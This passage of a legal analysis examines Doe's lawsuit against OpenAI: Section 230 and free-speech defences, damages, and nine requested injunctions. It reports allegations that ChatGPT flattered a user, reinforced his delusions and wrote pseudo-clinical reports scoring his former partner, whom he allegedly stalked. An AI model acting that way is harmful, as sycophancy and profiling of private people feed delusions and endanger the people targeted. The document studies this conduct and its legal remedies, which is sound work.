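OpenAI's most useful precedent may be *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019). Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend created fake profiles of him on Grindr, a dating app for gay men, and told other users that Herrick wanted rough sex and would pretend to resist. More than a thousand men responded, and many went to his home or workplace. Herrick and others complained to Grindr about a hundred times and got only automated replies.

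Like Doe, Herrick argued that the product was defective, saying Grindr should have built the app to detect and block abusive users. A federal appeals court in New York ruled against him because the harm came from what his former boyfriend had written and the claims would have made Grindr responsible for failing to remove it. The court also rejected his complaint that Grindr had not warned him about impersonation. He had closed his account more than a year before the fake profiles appeared, so a warning when he joined would not have prevented the harm.

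Herrick v. Grindr shows that Section 230 can defeat a victim's claims even after a hundred complaints. But Grindr only displayed the fake profiles, whereas OpenAI's program allegedly wrote the reports about Doe. Herrick would have had a much stronger case if Grindr had written the invitations itself. The decision also does not bind California courts.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is better for Doe. Three young men died in a car crash after travelling at more than 110 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat, which had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photograph. Many users wrongly believed that the app would reward them for going faster than 100. The parents sued Snap for designing a product that encouraged dangerous driving. The court let the suit continue because Snap could have made the app safer without changing anything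 its users posted.

Doe can make the same argument about training a model not to confirm delusions. OpenAI could object that its design is visible only in text, while Snap's filter measured a car's speed. That objection may matter under the First Amendment, but it does little to help OpenAI under Section 230, because OpenAI's own model produces the text.

Doe can use *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) to support her claim that OpenAI should have warned people. The plaintiff in that case was a different woman using the same pseudonym. Two men found her through Model Mayhem, a networking site for models, lured her to a fake audition, then drugged and raped her. She alleged that the site's owner already knew what they were doing. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not block her claim because the owner could have warned its users without removing any of their posts. The court did not decide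 whether the owner had a duty to warn her, so the ruling helps Doe with Section 230 but not with the harder question of whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

OpenAI might also argue that its decisions about the user's account were a kind of moderation. In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a federal judge in California held that Section 230 protected X from a suit over a suspended account, even though an AI system had allegedly selected the account for suspension (Morrison Foerster, 2025). In *Bogard v. TikTok*, according to the law firm King & Spalding, the plaintiffs argued that offering a way to report harmful videos gave the platforms a duty to handle reports properly. The judge dismissed the case twice, the second time in an *Order Granting Defendants’ Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*. Both times, the companies had relied on Section 230, the First Amendment and weaknesses in the claims.

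Both cases involved services that show one person's posts to others. Restoring an account on X lets someone publish again, whereas restoring this ChatGPT account let Doe's former partner use a program that writes. Doe was also asking OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from producing more reports about her, rather than to take down something he had posted, so a court could enforce her claim without treating the company as a publisher of his words.

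California's state courts have been fairly sceptical of Section 230 in cases about design. In November 2025 a state judge again refused to let it end claims that social media companies had harmed young users, and sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). Those companies had a better Section 230 argument than OpenAI, because other people wrote most of what their users saw. Section 230 may remove small parts of Doe's case, such as the encoded message, but it is unlikely to defeat all of it.

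### Free speech and a chatbot's replies

The First Amendment could cause Doe more difficulty, because it can protect a company's own words. OpenAI has not been reported to have argued in her case that the amendment protects ChatGPT's replies. The company appears to have argued this in Florida, where the widow of a man killed at Florida State University argued in October that the amendment could not protect OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

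ChatGPT has no rights, so a company making this argument has to rely on its users' rights or its own. It can claim that users have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produces it. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT about a banned political party has an interest in the answer even though no person wrote it. The company can also claim that the replies express its own choices, since its staff decide how the model should behave.

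In *Garcia*, the Character.AI case, Judge Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, as National Law Review explains. The case settled before she decided the question, and the Supreme Court has not decided it either. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court said that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to display, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned in a separate opinion whether that would hold if they left the choice to an AI.

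A paragraph seems to be speech even if a program wrote it. If chatbot replies were not speech, a state could presumably forbid chatbots to criticise the governor. Courts could avoid that result by treating the replies as speech and then deciding whether the First Amendment protects them in each case. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, points out in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that speech does not automatically receive constitutional protection.

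California precedents on negligence are divided. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), a group of young people sexually assaulted a nine-year-old girl, allegedly imitating a scene in a television film. An appeals court held that she could not sue the network for negligence unless the film had incited the attack, because broadcasters would otherwise avoid any subject that a disturbed viewer might copy. OpenAI could make the same argument about a product with hundreds of millions of users.

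Doe could cite *Weirum*, in which a radio station's contest led to a fatal crash. The California Supreme Court rejected the station's free-speech defence, reasoning that a person who causes a physical injury is not excused merely because they used words. ChatGPT's alleged conduct resembles the contest more than NBC's film. ChatGPT wrote for one man, based on what he had told it about himself, and could have changed its answers as he grew more suspicious, whereas NBC showed everyone the same story.

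The private subject of the reports also helps her case. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a building company had filed for bankruptcy. The Supreme Court gave the agency's report less protection than a newspaper article on public affairs because it concerned a purely private matter. A percentage score for a former girlfriend's integrity is at least as private. However, the ruling concerned damages for defamation, which Doe does not claim. It also helps her less with replies about medicine or government surveillance, because courts protect even foolish opinions on those subjects.

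The free-speech defence also conflicts with Section 230. To use Section 230, OpenAI has to attribute ChatGPT's words to the user, which makes it hard to argue that they express the company's own views. Defendants may argue alternatives, and OpenAI could reduce the conflict by relying on the user's right to receive the replies. But it would then be defending his right to receive psychological reports about the plaintiff, whom he allegedly stalked.

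Neither defence applies well to OpenAI's decision to restore his account, because Doe can describe that decision to a jury without quoting anything ChatGPT wrote. If the court accepts that the chatbot's replies are protected speech, her claims about sycophancy may fail while her claims about the account continue.

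## The permanent changes and damages Doe asks for

If any of Doe's claims survive these defences, a jury would decide how much money she receives, and a judge would decide whether OpenAI has to change ChatGPT. Doe asks for compensatory damages, punitive damages, interest, lawyers' fees and nine permanent orders. She gives no figure for the damages. California bars plaintiffs from stating an amount for punitive damages, or for any damages in a personal injury case.

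### Compensation and the user's share of the blame

Compensatory damages would cover Doe's distress, her damaged reputation and her economic losses. She can prove lost income or a hotel bill with documents, but jurors have no formula for valuing months of fear, so they have to choose a sum they consider reasonable.

Doe wants the defendants held "jointly and severally" liable, which means she could collect the whole award from any of them. California allows this for economic losses. For non-economic damages, such as those for distress, humiliation and injury to reputation, voters in 1986 limited each defendant's liability to its share of the fault, and a jury can assign a share to someone who is not a party to the case. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a man attacked in a bar's car park sued the bar. The jury put 75 per cent of the fault on the attacker, 20 per cent on the bar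 and 5 per cent on the victim. An appeals court held that the bar owed only 20 per cent of the non-economic damages.

Suppose a jury values Doe's distress and damaged reputation at $1 million and her lost business at $200,000, and assigns 20 per cent of the fault to OpenAI and the rest to her former partner. OpenAI would owe $200,000 for the distress and reputation and the full $200,000 for the lost business, or $400,000 in total. Doe would have to sue her former partner for the other $800,000, which he may be unable to pay.

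### Punitive damages

Punitive damages punish a defendant and discourage others from doing the same. To win them under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, Doe needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a higher standard than she faces on the rest of her case. Malice includes "despicable" conduct by a defendant who knew of a probable danger to others and deliberately failed to avoid it. Doe therefore doesn't have to prove that OpenAI wanted to hurt her, but she does have to prove more than ordinary carelessness.

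Edelson PC alleges "conscious disregard" of safety in all five claims that could lead to damages. It does not use the word "despicable", which legislators added to the definition in 1987 to make punitive damages harder to win. OpenAI could ask the judge to strike the request for punitive damages on that ground, though Doe could probably fix the wording.

A bigger obstacle is the rule that a company owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, a director or a "managing agent" took part in it, approved it or knowingly employed a dangerous person. A managing agent is someone with real authority over company policy. The support worker who signed himself "Jomar" almost certainly had no such authority, and whoever restored the account, if it was a person, probably didn't either. Doe would therefore have to show that senior people knew OpenAI was mishandling dangerous accounts,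 or that they released GPT-4o despite knowing the harm it could do.

*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981) is a model for the second approach. Richard Grimshaw, aged 13, was badly burned when a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Jurors heard that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was dangerous and had rejected cheap improvements. They awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award. Doe has no comparable evidence yet. OpenAI also withdrew the flattering update within days in April 2025, which makes indifference harder to prove, at least for that episode.

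Even if Doe wins, the damages might not affect OpenAI much. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. In the invented example, punitive damages of nine times OpenAI's $400,000 in compensatory damages would be $3.6 million, a small sum for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

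### Why the orders matter to the fees

Doe cannot recover damages under her sixth claim, which relies on the Unfair Competition Law. She paid OpenAI nothing, so a court probably has no money to return to her either. The claim is useful to her mainly as a basis for the nine orders she asks for.

The orders could also determine who pays her lawyers. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own, but Edelson PC relies on section 1021.5 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which lets a judge make the loser pay if the case enforced an important public right and significantly benefited the public or a large group. The judge also considers whether the plaintiff's own financial stake was enough to justify the cost of suing. An order that protected other stalking victims would therefore be a good basis for fees, unlike a large payment to Doe alone.

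### The nine orders

Damages alone are unlikely to make users safer, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's report *Designing Technology Remedies*, which cites earlier litigation over tobacco, opioids and e-cigarettes. Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) wrote the report partly with lawyers from Tech Justice Law, which is suing OpenAI, so they have an interest in that conclusion. The conclusion is still plausible for a company that could treat an occasional award as a business expense.

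Doe asks the court to order the following:

- **Limits on what ChatGPT may write:** OpenAI must (a) stop providing unlicensed psychology or therapy, (b) prohibit clinical or diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people, (c) prevent ChatGPT from reinforcing delusions or targeting identifiable people, and (d) prevent it from presenting a user's claims as an authoritative evaluation.
- **Disclosures:** It must (e) prominently disclose the risks of dependency, reinforced delusions and misuse.
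- **Account enforcement:** It must (f) intervene when users become dangerous, (g) promptly review credible reports of stalking and similar harm, and (h) preserve safety flags and act on them.
- **Outside monitoring:** It must (i) accept independent monitoring and regular audits.

Edelson PC writes that one purpose of the lawsuit is to compel OpenAI to warn the people its records identify as targets, but none of the nine orders Doe asks for would require a warning. None would permanently ban her former partner either. Doe asked for warnings and a ban in her emergency application, so her lawyers may be relying on the complaint's standard request for any further relief the court thinks proper to cover both.

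### Limits on what ChatGPT may write

To comply with the first four orders, OpenAI would have to train its models to recognise the forbidden requests and answer them differently. It would probably also need a separate program to check the replies. An auditor could test the result with a fixed set of conversations, counting the harmful replies that got through. The auditor would also have to count the harmless requests that ChatGPT refused, because a chatbot that refused everything would give no harmful replies.

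The word "prevent" is a problem because no language model behaves perfectly. Even the updated GPT-5 fell short in 8 per cent of OpenAI's difficult mental health conversations, and many of those failures could violate an order to prevent ChatGPT from reinforcing delusions. A workable order would set a maximum failure rate on an agreed test and let the parties update the test as models changed.

The requested order against diagnostic-style analyses would have stopped the reports on Doe, with their diagnoses, scores and recommendations, but it would also block legitimate uses. A woman might write that her husband reads her messages, controls her money and threatens to take the children, and ask whether this is abuse. ChatGPT could not answer honestly without analysing the behaviour of a man who is identifiable even if she never names him. The order would also forbid ChatGPT from turning a psychologist's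 rough notes on a patient into a clinical summary.

An exception for victims of abuse would not be enough, because Doe's former partner also presented himself as a victim. ChatGPT usually cannot tell which of two people is lying about a relationship, but it can control the form of its answer. It could tell a woman that her husband's conduct, as she describes it, is controlling and dangerous, and suggest a helpline, without diagnosing him or giving him a score out of 120. Doe's former partner could misuse the same kind of answer, but it would look much less like a professional finding about Doe.

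The psychologist needs an exception based on a verified account, since anyone can type that they are a clinician. Illinois's 2025 law against AI therapy takes a similar approach, letting licensed professionals use AI for work such as keeping therapy notes. The first order Doe requests has no such exception. Depending on what the judge counted as therapy, the order could also stop ChatGPT from comforting someone who can't sleep after a funeral.

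The order on authoritative presentation is the most practical of the four. A program can detect an integrity score or an invented hourly rate much more reliably than it can detect a delusion. The order would block little of value except some satire and fiction, which OpenAI could allow if ChatGPT labelled them clearly.

### Disclosures

OpenAI could add a warning to ChatGPT within days, and an auditor could easily check its wording and position. It would be better to test whether users remembered the warning and behaved differently after hours of conversation. The disclosure order wouldn't block any lawful use, but it would probably be the least helpful of the changes Doe requests, since the man in this case dismissed everyone who tried to warn him.

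### Account enforcement and the events of August 2025

To comply with the account orders, OpenAI would need a way for people who don't use ChatGPT to report someone who does. It would also need one file per user combining flags, appeals, emails and outside reports. Compliance with these orders would be easier to measure than compliance with orders about what ChatGPT writes. An auditor could check how many reports a human reviewed within, say, two days, and whether each restored account had a written explanation. The risks are that abusers would file false reports, employees would read more private conversations, and innocent people would wait longer to get their accounts back.

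Edelson PC words the request about safety flags in two ways. In the body of the complaint, the firm asks that OpenAI "preserve and act on" them, which could mean punishing people for false alarms. In the final list of requests, it adds that OpenAI must not disregard or reverse a flag "without documented review and justification", which would let the company correct its mistakes.

The rule might not have changed the decision of 29 August 2025. If a reviewer had read the flagged messages and found only theories about breathing, one sentence saying so would have satisfied the rule. If OpenAI had restored a group of accounts after a technical fault, a single memo about the fault might also have been enough. To make a difference, the rule would have to require a separate review of each account, and the reviewer would have to look for dangers other than weapons. Otherwise, the reviewer could still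 have missed the reports on Doe.

It would have been more useful in November, combined with the order on stalking reports. Whoever opened Doe's email would have seen the weapons flag, the reason for the reversal and the link her former partner had sent in August. Those would have been ample reason to examine the account, and probably to suspend it. Doe's lawyers would also now have a document explaining why OpenAI restored his access.

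### Outside monitoring

American regulators often require independent audits when they settle cases with technology companies. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Framework for Remedy* (2025), a working draft, drew on nearly 100 remedies and settlements, including agreements with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

An audit can miss serious problems. Facebook agreed to regular privacy assessments after an FTC investigation, and its assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, found the company's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. In that period, Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. An auditor at OpenAI should therefore send test reports and try forbidden requests as well as read the company's procedures. Monitoring would not block any lawful use, but the auditor might see private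 conversations, so OpenAI should remove names from most samples.

Meta's August 2026 settlement with several states has run into the same difficulty. It imposes binding protections for young users of Facebook and Instagram, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design* notes that important decisions about how to evaluate those protections have not yet been made.

### Can one plaintiff change the product for everyone?

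California law allows a single plaintiff to ask for changes that protect the public. Sharon McGill bought a Citibank plan that was supposed to help with her credit card bill if she lost her job, and later sued over how the bank marketed the plan and handled her claim. Citibank argued that her card agreement required private arbitration and ruled out any order for the public's benefit.

The California Supreme Court refused to enforce that waiver. As Chin wrote in *McGill v. Citibank, N.A.* (2017), public injunctive relief is mainly aimed at "prohibiting unlawful acts that threaten future injury to the general public". A person who has lost money or property through an unfair practice can ask for this relief without bringing a class action. The American Bar Association's *Can You Spot a “Public” Injunction in California?* (2024) explains that later disputes over what counts as a public injunction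 have often been about arbitration clauses. Doe should be able to avoid most of that dispute because she never agreed to OpenAI's terms. The nine permanent orders would mainly protect other people, unlike the temporary order against her former partner's account, which mainly protected her.

*McGill* only allows Doe to ask for an injunction. An injunction also has to be clear enough for the defendant to know what would violate it, because a violation can be punished as contempt of court. "Unlicensed psychology", "meaningful" protocols and "delusional beliefs" are all open to dispute. OpenAI would have to decide, for instance, whether a user who says God speaks to her is religious or ill. Courts accept some general wording if the facts of the case give it a definite meaning, and the reports on Doe would help define "diagnostic-style".

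Free speech is a harder problem for the limits on what ChatGPT can write. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), a neighbour had accused a restaurant of selling drugs and making sex videos. The California Supreme Court held that a judge could forbid her to repeat statements found defamatory at trial, but it rejected a broader order. By analogy, a court might forbid OpenAI to reproduce specific false reports about Doe. The second order she requests would ban analyses of anyone, including accurate ones, and is probably too broad if ChatGPT's replies count as protected speech.

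Rules on reviewing stalking reports and recording reversals are much safer, since they don't control what ChatGPT writes. If Doe wins, the court is more likely to grant those orders, perhaps with a narrow ban on fake professional scores, than to grant all nine as her lawyers wrote them.

### What has changed since the events

OpenAI can argue that it has already made many of the changes. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a person's social needs, which may include ChatGPT.

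| Doe's request | Closest later measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on writing | Newer models do better with delusions in OpenAI's tests; California bars AI systems from implying that a licensed human is giving the advice | A ban on diagnosing or scoring private people |
| Disclosures | SB 243 requires a notice if users could mistake the chatbot for a person | Warnings about delusions and dependency |
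| Account enforcement | OpenAI loosened its criteria for police referrals and says it looks for banned users' other accounts | Prompt review of victims' reports and written reasons for reversals |
| Outside monitoring | SB 243 requires annual reports on suicide-related safeguards from July 2027 | Independent audits of how OpenAI handles delusions and stalking |

OpenAI can also easily undo voluntary changes. In November 2025, after a year of problems with flattery, it made its models warmer again. Doe could cite this as a reason for a binding order.

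OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT two months before Doe sued, which creates another difficulty for her. An injunction prevents future harm, so she generally has to show that the conduct is continuing or likely to recur. The court in *McGill* said it was too early to demand that proof because the case had not gone beyond the dispute over arbitration, but Doe will need it eventually.

None of the nine orders mentions GPT-4o, however. To get the four limits on writing, Doe would need evidence that current models still produce hostile reports or encourage delusions, which her lawyers could gather by testing those models. The account orders depend on how OpenAI's staff and systems handle dangerous users, so GPT-4o's retirement hardly affects them. The retirement doesn't affect her claim for damages, which are for past harm.

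Other plaintiffs are still suing over harm to users. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced suits in October for Mariah Hill, who had longed to communicate with a dead loved one, and Garrett Works, who had wanted a reliable source of information. Both allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused psychosis. Jacob Irwin of Wisconsin, whose amended complaint Tech Justice Law (2025) published, also wants orders to protect other users. If several plaintiffs win such orders from different judges, OpenAI could face conflicting orders about the same chatbot. That is a good reason for one judge to handle the product-wide requests, even if Doe's damages claim goes ahead separately.

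Public officials could also seek these changes. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, with long identical passages. California was not among the eight, but its attorney general could sue under the Unfair Competition Law without showing any lost money or property. The state could therefore ask for the same orders even if Doe could not prove a financial loss.
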